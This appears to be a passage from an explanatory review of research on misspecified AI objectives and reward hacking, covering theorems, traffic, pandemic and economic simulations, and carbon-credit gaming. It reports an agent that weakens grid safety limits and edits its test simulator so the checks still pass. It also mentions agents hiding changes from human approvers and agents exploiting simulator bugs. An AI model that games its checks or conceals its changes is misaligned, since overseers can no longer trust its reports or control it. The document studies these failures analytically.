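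Marklund and colleagues arrive at much larger figures. For a coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything that happens to the software, including requests, data and logs. They estimate that one record might take terabytes to specify and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of them. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which is prohibitive.

The terabyte figure is the weak part of this estimate, because d depends on how rare safe records are, not how long they are. If one record in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, whatever its length. For d to reach a terabyte, safe records would have to be at least as rare as one particular sequence of eight trillion coin tosses. That might be true if trillions of separate details all had to be right, but most lines in a server log could presumably be different without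 harming anyone. The case for "prohibitive" therefore rests mainly on how unlikely it is that any given outcome is attainable.

The bound applies however the designer supplies the information, whether in code, through human ratings or in a written list of principles. A societal objective can be as short as "Keep inflation at 2 percent", which is 27 characters long. A human central banker given this objective also has a legal mandate, professional habits and the knowledge that nobody wants price stability if it causes a famine. An AI system trained on a large part of human writing would also contain this knowledge, but it counts towards the bound only if it is part of the objective that the system pursues.

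### A coding agent on the power grid

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today, which the utility company keeps if the agent does nothing. If the agent acts at random, the company may see a few minor disruptions. The agent would need considerable skill just to write a change that the company accepts.

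Suppose a highly capable agent maximises a proxy that rewards having fewer outages and keeping the software passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests they were supposed to pass.

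If the proxy counts outages without regard to size, a nationwide blackout counts the same as a brief local shutdown. The agent can then improve its expected score by risking one blackout to prevent hundreds of shutdowns. The designer could fix this by counting the customers affected. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular flaw once they know about it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. They worry that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. Engineers usually deal with this by learning from small failures, which works as long as the failures stay small.

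The example leaves out the people who would have to approve the relaxed limits, and they are part of why the random agent was harmless. A capable agent would have to get past them, perhaps by hiding the change or persuading them to approve it. A country can also normally recover from a blackout, even a severe one.

### A little optimisation can beat none

A designer who can't supply enough information can instead make the agent optimise less. Marklund and colleagues represent optimisation pressure by a number λ. At λ = 0, the agent picks at random among the best uninformed policies, so it achieves the contemporary value. As λ rises, it puts more probability on policies with high proxy scores, in proportion to

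e^(λ × expected proxy score)

They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of pressure above zero at which the agent beats the contemporary value on average. This requires only that some of the policies it starts from may turn out better than others. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". The proxy in their proof combines a weak signal of the true objective with random noise, so slight pressure to raise the proxy score also slightly raises the true score on average.

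An invented example shows how the benefit can turn into disaster. Suppose an agent has a million ordinary policies, half with a true value of 0.6 and half with a true value of 0.4, and one ruinous policy with a true value of 0. The proxy ranks the ordinary policies correctly, scoring the better ones 1 and the worse ones 0, but it mistakenly scores the ruinous policy 2.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the ruinous policy | Average true value |
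|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 in 26,000 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4 percent | 0.57 |
| 13 | 47 percent | 0.32 |
| 20 | 99.9 percent | less than 0.001 |

The ruinous policy hardly matters at low pressure because it is one in a million, but at high pressure the agent almost always finds it. Someone who raised the pressure gradually from 0 to 10 and watched only the average result would have seen little reason to worry.

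The theorem guarantees that a good level of pressure exists, but it doesn't show the designer how to find that level, and the gain could be tiny. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by using the penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied, though the penalty is less reliable when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce the good a system can do.

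### What the theorem assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the true scores of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent that learned people hated a famine in March would learn nothing about whether they would hate one in April. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. They group outcomes into cells so that people value every outcome in a cell equally. The agent knows the cells, so it can generalise perfectly within each cell but not at all between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cell.

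Marklund and colleagues think this does not make the requirement manageable. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A whole cell is then as hard to reach as a single outcome, so the requirement in the worked example stays at 2.3 million bits.

The requirement is far smaller if attainability varies within a cell. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Each cell then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4.

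Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes. There are countless possible years in which the lights stay on, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. But similar outcomes often become impossible together. If a country runs out of fuel, for example, it loses every version of a normal winter. The second theorem also assumes that the agent groups outcomes as people do, which is a strong assumption to make about a machine. A low bound means only that the theorem gives no reason to think an objective is unsafe, and the objective could still be unsafe.

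*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) drops the independence assumption but reaches a weaker conclusion. It examines whether an AI system could pass a strict test of its values and still be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, making one of them turn at 0.7 or 0.4, and making both turn at 0, because the trains would crash. An agent that agrees about the first three cases but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains, even though it is right about three cases out of four.

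Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough in a world that varies continuously. However small the permitted error, they can construct an objective that matches human values almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst possible state. This objective passes the test, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up at the spike. Wrong weights can also do serious damage. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely.

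These results show that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the spike unnatural and saying they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Marklund and colleagues reach a conclusion about average performance, but only by making assumptions about how preferences and attainability are distributed. Estimating the risk from a real system would require knowing what mistakes its training tends to produce, which neither paper provides.

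The information bound also assumes that the designer fixes the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. In the worked example, the designer needs a million safe choices only because nobody knows which group of outcomes will be attainable. If the agent could first find the attainable group and then ask, one choice would be enough, and it would take 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore see continual learning of human preferences as a possible solution, though it works only if the agent asks about the right things and accepts the answers.

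Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning for a limited time and then deploy it without further training. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, but acts on habits it learned in training. Some researchers fear that it might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods, but they leave open when a model that has stopped training is safe, which is a large gap for anyone applying the theorem to deployed systems.

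### Catastrophe as the loss of what people have built

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) changes the definition of catastrophe that the same researchers used earlier. It calls their earlier approach problematic because that approach depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would actually do. That isn't obvious, and it is part of the disagreement over AI risk.

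The new definition also uses two reference points. The *baseline value* is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, including any improvements that people would go on to make. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this exact, Marklund and colleagues take the simplest probability distribution over possible histories, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and require it to be independent of what people want. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is "η-catastrophic" if

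V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, which counts as a catastrophe only if η is tiny. At η = 1, the world has lost everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary world. In a toy world of 48 by 48 squares, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half the value. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from how good things already are and 3.7 from improvements that people are expected to make later.

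Marklund and colleagues' main example is Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. They consider a world of a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents, in which people have spent a long time building a city. A program that turns this world into a jumble by filling every cell at random needs only 12 characters, apart from some standard wrapping code. They argue informally that no program that short could describe a beautiful park or a sophisticated building. This depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the ideal city has the shortest description, but the researchers regard such languages as abnormal.

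A 12-character program is also very unlikely to produce the city that the designer would hate most. For a designer afraid of spiders, that might be a city where every building looks like one. The orthogonal value is therefore far better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues intend this because the usual worry about AI is indifference, not malice. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without meaning to, but the animals would be worse off if people set out to torture them. Cross and colleagues, by contrast, use the unqualified word "catastrophic" only for the worst possible result.

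With the new definition, Marklund and colleagues no longer have to assume that an agent with an unrelated goal would wreck the world, or that random behaviour is harmless. They concede that random behaviour might be very destructive in some environments. In this paper they define catastrophe but don't show that any AI system would cause one, and they give no new version of the information bound.

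In both papers, a catastrophe is the loss of the value that people have built up, and it need not involve extinction. The collapse of a country's power grid, banks and hospitals could qualify even if most of its people survived.

The new definition can even miss an existential risk, because it uses averages. Suppose the baseline value is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI system that has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, and otherwise doubles the baseline, scores 10 on average, so it counts as harmless under this definition.

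The definition also doesn't separately measure whether people can recover. It adds up value over time, giving less weight to later periods. In the toy world, each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the first 22 steps carry about 90 percent of the total weight. A collapse that lasted 22 steps and ended in full recovery would score almost as badly as one that lasted forever. Less discounting would give permanent damage more weight, but the designer has to choose the discount rate.

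## AI agents that set pandemic, traffic and economic policy in simulation

Experiments can show which mistakes a trained agent makes, which theorems about misspecified objectives can't. Researchers can't test an AI system by letting it run a country, but they can let it set policy in a simulated epidemic or tax system and compare the score it was trained on with the score they cared about. Until 2022, most of the evidence on reward hacking consisted of individual cases like the boat race. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to study it systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, trained agents on each one, and scored them on a true reward that wasn't used in training.

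### Nine flawed objectives

Two of the four simulators involve public policy. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to two and then one. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees each day's test results but not the true number of infections. It can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. In the third simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays the Atari game River Raid.

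Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong *weights* includes the right concerns but misjudges their relative importance. A proxy with the wrong *concept* (an "ontological" error, in their terms) uses different concerns to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong *scope* covers only some places or times. If a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

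| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | – |
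| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | – |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

As the agents became more capable, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. The five included one of the four proxies with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. But Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies by hand, so these fractions don't measure how often real objectives fail.

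### The car that never merged and the early lockdown

The clearest failure involved a car that had to merge onto a highway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the car merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Those with larger networks kept the average speed high by stopping the car on the slip road and leaving it there.

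A hypothetical example shows how keeping a car from merging can raise the proxy score, average speed. Suppose nineteen cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If it stays put and the others drive at 60 km/h, the average is 57 km/h. The proxy score is higher in the second case, but one passenger never gets to work and the average commuting time rises.

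The pandemic agent's proxy reward included public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger agents learned to impose restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward also includes political cost, though many epidemiologists would call it good policy. Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions may provoke unrest when the public can't yet see an outbreak.

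The researchers therefore decided which objective was the "true" one. In the diabetes simulator, they took the view of a patient who is short of money. The larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin, at about $0.32 a unit, that it cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at about $1,350 each. A later study of the same simulator did roughly the opposite, treating the patient's health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The owner of a household robot can decide what its true objective is, but people in a country would disagree about whether the early lockdown was a failure.

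### Wrong objectives that did no harm

Four of the nine proxies caused no loss of true reward as the agents' networks grew. One of the four gave too little weight to health in a pandemic, which sounds like the most dangerous mistake of the nine. In the game River Raid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score, which comes partly from shooting enemies. Larger agents flew better, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so the true score rose too.

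Some of the peaceful River Raid agents found a bug in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running. This makes the harmless cases less reassuring, because those agents earned a high proxy score for surviving without firing when they weren't playing the game.

The River Raid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm when the researchers increased the size of the network. But when they trained an agent for longer instead, true reward rose at first and then fell. A proxy that passes one test of greater capability can fail another, so a finding that it is harmless applies only to the range tested.

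### How sudden is sudden?

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops "phase transitions", by analogy with water freezing. Above a certain size, agents behave in a qualitatively different way, the proxy score jumps and true reward drops sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller agents' results would not have predicted the blocked slip road.

Each point on such a plot is a separate agent trained from scratch, though, and the researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The jump is between one model and the next larger one, and they did not observe any single agent suddenly changing its behaviour. The nearest real equivalent would be a government that replaces its planning system with a more capable version and keeps the old objective because it has always worked.

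Capabilities other than size also mattered. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and true reward fell. When the pandemic agent had better information, because the simulated government tested more people, it achieved a similar proxy score and slightly lower true reward. These effects were smaller than the phase transitions, but they give reason to doubt that better data will fix a flawed objective.

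Pan and colleagues tested whether an automatic detector could catch the change without seeing the true reward. They gave the detector a trusted agent of modest size, and it had to pick out the problematic agents by how differently they acted from the trusted one. They tried several ways of measuring that difference. Each detector's score is how often it ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one, and random guessing would score 50 percent. On the pandemic task, the three detectors they reported scored 45, 60 and 88 percent. The detector that did best there scored only 57 percent on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. The test sets were also small (13 pandemic agents, six of them problematic), so even the 88 percent is uncertain.

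### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

Most of these proxies were reasonable. Pan and colleagues found that true and proxy rewards usually had a clear positive correlation, even where reward hacking occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

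This definition is more practical than the one from Skalse and colleagues, which almost no proxy meets. It also helps explain why sensible people choose average speed as a proxy. Among human drivers, fast traffic goes with short commutes, because drivers rarely stop on a slip road and stay there. The correlation fails only when an agent creates situations that the designers had no reason to imagine.

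Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, among others. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and less negative values are better. The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Simulator | Trusted policy | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy, best restraint | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
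| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty for straying from the trusted policy, the traffic agent did about 25 times as badly as the simulated human drivers. Developers of language models use a similar penalty. The usual version compares the agent's actions with those the trusted policy would take in the same situation, while Laidlaw and colleagues' version compares how often each policy ends up in each situation.

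In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, penalising unusual actions brought no clear improvement over the trusted policy, but penalising unusual situations did. In the diabetes simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at every step looks almost identical to it action by action, but over many hours the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Small deviations could also add up to serious harm with an economic planner whose every decision looks close to normal.

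Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let G be the gain in proxy score over the trusted policy and H the gain in true reward, both measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and let D measure how unusual the agent's situations and actions are (the chi-squared divergence, which punishes rare events more heavily than the KL divergence does). Then

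H ≥ (1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²) × D)]

When G = 0.6 and D = 1, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, the formula allows true reward to fall by up to 1.18 standard deviations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked with the same simulators. Instead of adding a penalty to one proxy, they train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. They obtain an exact expression for this worst case:

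H ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

With the same figures, the guaranteed gain at a correlation of 0.9 is almost unchanged, at 0.19. At a correlation of 0.3, the worst possible fall shrinks from 1.18 to 0.58, so the improvement is largest for poor proxies.

In the pandemic simulator, the true reward gave political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the proxy left it out. Liu and colleagues found that their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method, and remained competitive on the true reward. They also scored the agents on 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights for the traffic and pandemic objectives, to test how the agents would do if the true objective were different. Their main method had the highest average score and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. A second version, which assumes that the designers know every relevant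 concern and are unsure only about the weights, lost its advantage when the true reward included a concern the designers had left out.

Both methods depend on a trusted policy and on knowing r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result for each task: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for diabetes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do.

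The guarantees also no longer hold if the agent does anything that the trusted policy never does. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still did such things, because the network meant to detect unusual situations hadn't been trained enough. In a country, the natural trusted policy is the way people run things today, but a government usually turns to a new planner because it wants something different.

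Restraining the agents also limits how much they can improve outcomes. In traffic and diabetes, the best restrained agents achieved about 85 percent of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. In the pandemic they achieved only about a fifth, because much of the possible improvement required acting very differently from the trusted policy. A government in the middle of an epidemic might be tempted to loosen the restraint.

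### When the taxpayers learn too

The simulated drivers and patients in these experiments follow fixed rules, but *The AI Economist*, a 2022 study by Zheng and colleagues, trains both the simulated taxpayers and the planner that taxes them. The taxpayers are workers with different skills who gather materials, trade and build houses, and each learns to balance its income against the effort of earning it. The planner learns to set income-tax rates that balance equality against productivity. The workers adapt when the planner changes the rates, and the planner then adapts to their new behavior.

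Some of the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This works if the top slice of income has a lower rate than the slice below it. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 50 in total, while one who earns 100 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 35.

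This is an example of adversarial Goodhart. The planner taxes workers on their yearly income, so they shift income between years to pay less tax. Nobody programmed this strategy, and it appeared only because the workers could respond to the tax policy. A simulator that assumed people wouldn't change their behavior would have missed it and overstated the tax revenue.

### Language models with an interest rate to set

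Economists usually study policy with far more detailed simulators than this. Central banks, for example, use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, sets of equations in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks hit the economy. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six simulators of this general kind. At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a summary of how economic commentary has changed, then chooses a policy lever and how far to move it. Its reward depends on how close variables such as inflation and output are to their targets.

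Dubey and colleagues plan to train the language model by reinforcement learning but have not yet reported results for that. They have reported results for actions they chose by hand. The score is a loss, so lower is better. In a simulated recession, a small rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. When production costs jumped, a rate rise increased the loss from 2,664 to 2,996.

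Cutting rates in a recession is the textbook response, but it scores badly here, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the time horizon. An intervention has immediate costs, while its benefits can take several quarters to arrive, and the objective stopped counting too early. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the proxy had the wrong scope in time. An agent trained on it might learn to do nothing. That is less dramatic than the failures people usually fear from AI, but in a depression it could do a great deal of harm.

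One small interest rate rise lowered the loss by 1.6 in a simulation that combined high inflation with a weak economy, under an objective that gave inflation more weight. A rise ten times as large increased the loss by 9.6 under the standard weights. Dubey and colleagues take this as a sign that how a policy is judged depends on the weights, but the rises also differed in size, so the two tests can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the size.

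### An AI planner that raised GDP

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as a policymaker for a simulated US economy. They calibrated the simulator to national statistics and had simulated households decide how much to work and spend. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set taxes or pensions. In one condition, it chose a policy directly. In the other, it proposed several policies, ran each through the simulator, and picked one based on the results.

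The simulator made the planner much better at maximising whatever objective it was given. The table compares the two conditions in the final year, without a pandemic.

| Objective | What the planner chose with the simulator | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes | Generally lower and less progressive income tax | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| GDP, through pensions | Later retirement, mostly lower contributions | +3.10% | +2.05% |
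| Welfare, through taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| Pension savings | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

A tax is more progressive if its rate rises faster with income. In the first row, lower taxes raised take-home pay, people worked longer, firms produced more, and consumption rose. With a simulated epidemic in 2020, the gains were larger, with 15.28 percent more hours worked and 10.29 percent more GDP.

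Mi and colleagues present this as a success, and by their own standard it is, because the policy delivered the GDP they asked for. They also describe the trade-offs between GDP and the other objectives. The result would be reward hacking only if GDP were a proxy for something else, such as people's well-being, and the policy failed to deliver that. Governments often use GDP as such a proxy.

The policy that raised GDP may have made people worse off. Mi and colleagues report GDP, take-home income, hours and consumption for those runs, but not welfare or inequality. An extra hour of work adds to GDP, but in the household model they use as an illustration, it lowers a person's utility unless the extra consumption makes up for it. A less progressive tax also tends to favour people with high incomes. When the planner's objective was welfare, it moved taxes in the opposite direction, and welfare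 rose by 34.40 percent.

This still isn't proof, because each percentage compares the planner with a language model that had no simulator to consult, and that model's own choices may differ from one objective to another. The 34 percent is also a change in a utility score, so it doesn't mean that people were a third better off. The missing test is to calculate welfare under the GDP-maximising policy in the same simulator, which would take little work.

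### The Lucas critique

The simulated GDP gain may not fully carry over to a real economy. The simulator forecasts well in normal times. Its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 percent of the real figures, though it did not predict the collapse of 2020. But even an excellent forecasting model can be a poor guide to new policy. As the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976, people change their behavior when policy changes, so patterns in past data may no longer hold.

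Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a rule estimated from their behaviour under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose households saved half of every past tax rebate, and every rebate was a surprise. If the government then announces that it will pay a rebate every year, people may come to rely on it and spend all of it. The new policy would have destroyed a real pattern, much as in causal Goodhart.

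Economists responded with models that derive behaviour from people's preferences, constraints and expectations, which ought to change less when policy does. The DSGE models are of this kind. Mi and colleagues discuss the critique and use established economic theory for firms, banks and markets, but their simulated households follow a rule learned from survey records for 2014 to 2018. The households react when their circumstances change, but the rule stays the same whatever the government does, so unlike the workers in *The AI Economist*, they can't invent a new way to avoid tax.

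That rule is least accurate at predicting how much people work. When Mi and colleagues tested it on later records, its error in predicting changes in working hours was 0.94, on a scale where always guessing the average change would score 1. In the same records, 24.1 percent of people worked no hours at all, but the rule predicted this for only 7.0 percent. The planner raised GDP mainly by getting people to work more, so a large part of the gain depends on these predictions.

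### Optimising against a simulator's mistakes

Regressional Goodhart also applies when the measure is a simulator. Suppose a planner compares 100 tax policies, none of which would change GDP. If the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percent of GDP, the best-looking policy will appear to raise GDP by about 5 percent. The River Raid agents that froze their plane are a cruder example, since they found one large error and exploited it fully.

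*Economic World Model* used the same simulator to help choose policies and to measure the resulting GDP gains. The gains therefore show that the language model can use the simulator, which isn't trivial, but not that the simulator is accurate. We don't know how much of the gains came from the simulator's errors. The planner chose among policies that a language model had proposed, which is a much weaker search than millions of rounds of reinforcement learning. The effect of these errors may therefore be modest here, but it would grow with a stronger optimiser.

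A second simulator would be an obvious check, and Mi and colleagues did a small one for a different policy by comparing their simulator with an older economic model. They simulated the government bringing its borrowing forward in both. Both predicted higher consumption and lower investment at first, but output rose by 0.098 percent in the new simulator and fell by 0.489 percent in the older one. An agent told to raise output would therefore borrow early in the new simulator and avoid doing so in the older one. Mi and colleagues say the comparison can't establish which model is right.

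Engineers who train robots have an advantage here, because they can try the result on a real robot and correct the simulator. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) writes that reinforcement-learning researchers are used to "simulator omnipotence", meaning that they own the simulator that generates their data and can run it millions of times at almost no cost. Economists mostly have to learn from events that happened once, in which people's choices are hard to separate from their circumstances. Rawat concludes that the need for accurate simulators is one of the things that still limit the successes of reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains an agent on a simulated climate has the same problem.

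### What a simulated society leaves out

These experiments give good evidence that a reasonable proxy can track the true objective under ordinary behaviour, and that a more capable agent can then raise the proxy while doing worse on the objective. The evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reused the simulators that Pan and colleagues had introduced. All three studied the same blocked slip road, so their results on it are not independent discoveries.

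The size of the losses doesn't carry over to the real world. The traffic agent's score was 25 times worse than the human drivers' largely because a stopped car keeps adding to the total commuting time until the simulation ends. On a real slip road, the passenger would call the operator within minutes. In the pandemic simulator, the damage depends on the weight the researchers gave to political cost, and another team could have chosen half or twice that weight.

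The simulators can't produce an existential catastrophe, so the absence of one is little evidence about the risk. The experiments test two of the six things that have to go wrong together: a harmful omission and strong optimisation. The agent has authority over its simulated world by design, which doesn't show whether a real government would grant it. The simulations include no second country to which the failure could spread. The pandemic agent has three possible actions, and each run ends after 200 steps. The next run starts with a fresh population, so no damage can be permanent.

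The same simplicity removes protections that a real society has. Political cost in the pandemic simulator is a number subtracted from a score that the agent never receives. In a democracy, political cost also restrains the government, because people who are angry enough about an unexplained lockdown ignore it, sue, or vote out the government that ordered it.

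## Climate objectives and damage that cannot be undone

The real climate cannot be reset the way a simulated epidemic can. Much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit stays in the air for centuries, and extinct species do not come back. Climate policy also has many numerical measures that an AI system could pursue. The table lists four and shows how each could improve while the climate or people's lives get worse.

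| Objective | A way to improve the score | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions | Leave some sources out of the report | Warming continues, and nobody plans for it |
| Carbon credits earned | Make extra waste gas, then destroy it | Buyers of the credits emit more |
| CO2 in the air | Turn farmland into forest faster than food supplies can adjust | People go hungry, while other greenhouse gases don't count |
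| Global temperature | Reflect sunlight back into space | CO2 keeps building up and the oceans become more acidic |

Some chemical plants have already gamed carbon credits without any help from AI.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

Governments created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that they kept out of the air. Companies in rich countries could buy the credits and emit that much more themselves. The true objective was to limit warming at a lower cost, and the credits were the proxy.

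Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the planet far more per tonne than CO2. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) estimates that the equipment to burn HFC-23 cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run.

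Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and 30 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, a ratio of 3 percent. Burning the waste earns 351,000 credits, worth $3.5 million at a cautious $10 each. In China, the price of HCFC-22 fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, so the refrigerant would have sold for between $1.2 million and $2.1 million. China taxed the credit revenue at 65 percent, but the remaining $1.2 million equalled the plant's sales at the lower price. If the plant halved its waste ratio, it would lose half its credits.

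The rules had two caps to limit this incentive. A plant could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The waste ratio used to calculate the credits was capped at 3 percent or the plant's lowest ratio in those years, whichever was less. A plant therefore gained nothing by raising its waste ratio above the cap, but it still lost money if the ratio fell below it.

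Many plants ran exactly at the cap or just above it, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's analysis of more than 160 monitoring reports. The most telling evidence comes from two plants that used up their yearly allowance early and then could earn no credits for one reporting period. Both ran at much lower waste ratios in that period, and one reached 1.1 percent. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year.

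*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found the same drop in waste when plants could not earn credits, and concluded that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made. A panel of the CDM's technical advisers was less sure. In the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, the panel accepted the allegations about specific plants but noted that others behaved differently. Demand for HCFC-22 was well above the amount that could earn credits, and a plant that stopped after reaching its limit might have scheduled its annual maintenance for then.

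Munnings and colleagues think the scheme probably made little difference to warming overall. They studied 12 plants between 2006 and 2013 and compared the credits issued for reductions that weren't real with the real reductions that earned no credits. The uncredited reductions were large because the caps stayed at old production levels while the industry grew, and the plants burned the extra waste anyway. In the central estimate, the two amounts almost cancel out. Across all the scenarios, the net effect ranges from an increase of 147 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to a decrease of 555 million tonnes. The central estimate relies on one expert's view of how fast a typical plant's emissions would have grown without the CDM, which nobody can observe.

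Even if the scheme had no net effect on the climate, it was a very expensive way to burn gas. Revenue from the credits was up to 78 times what the projects cost to build and run, according to European Commission figures in EUbusiness' *Emissions Trading* (2010).

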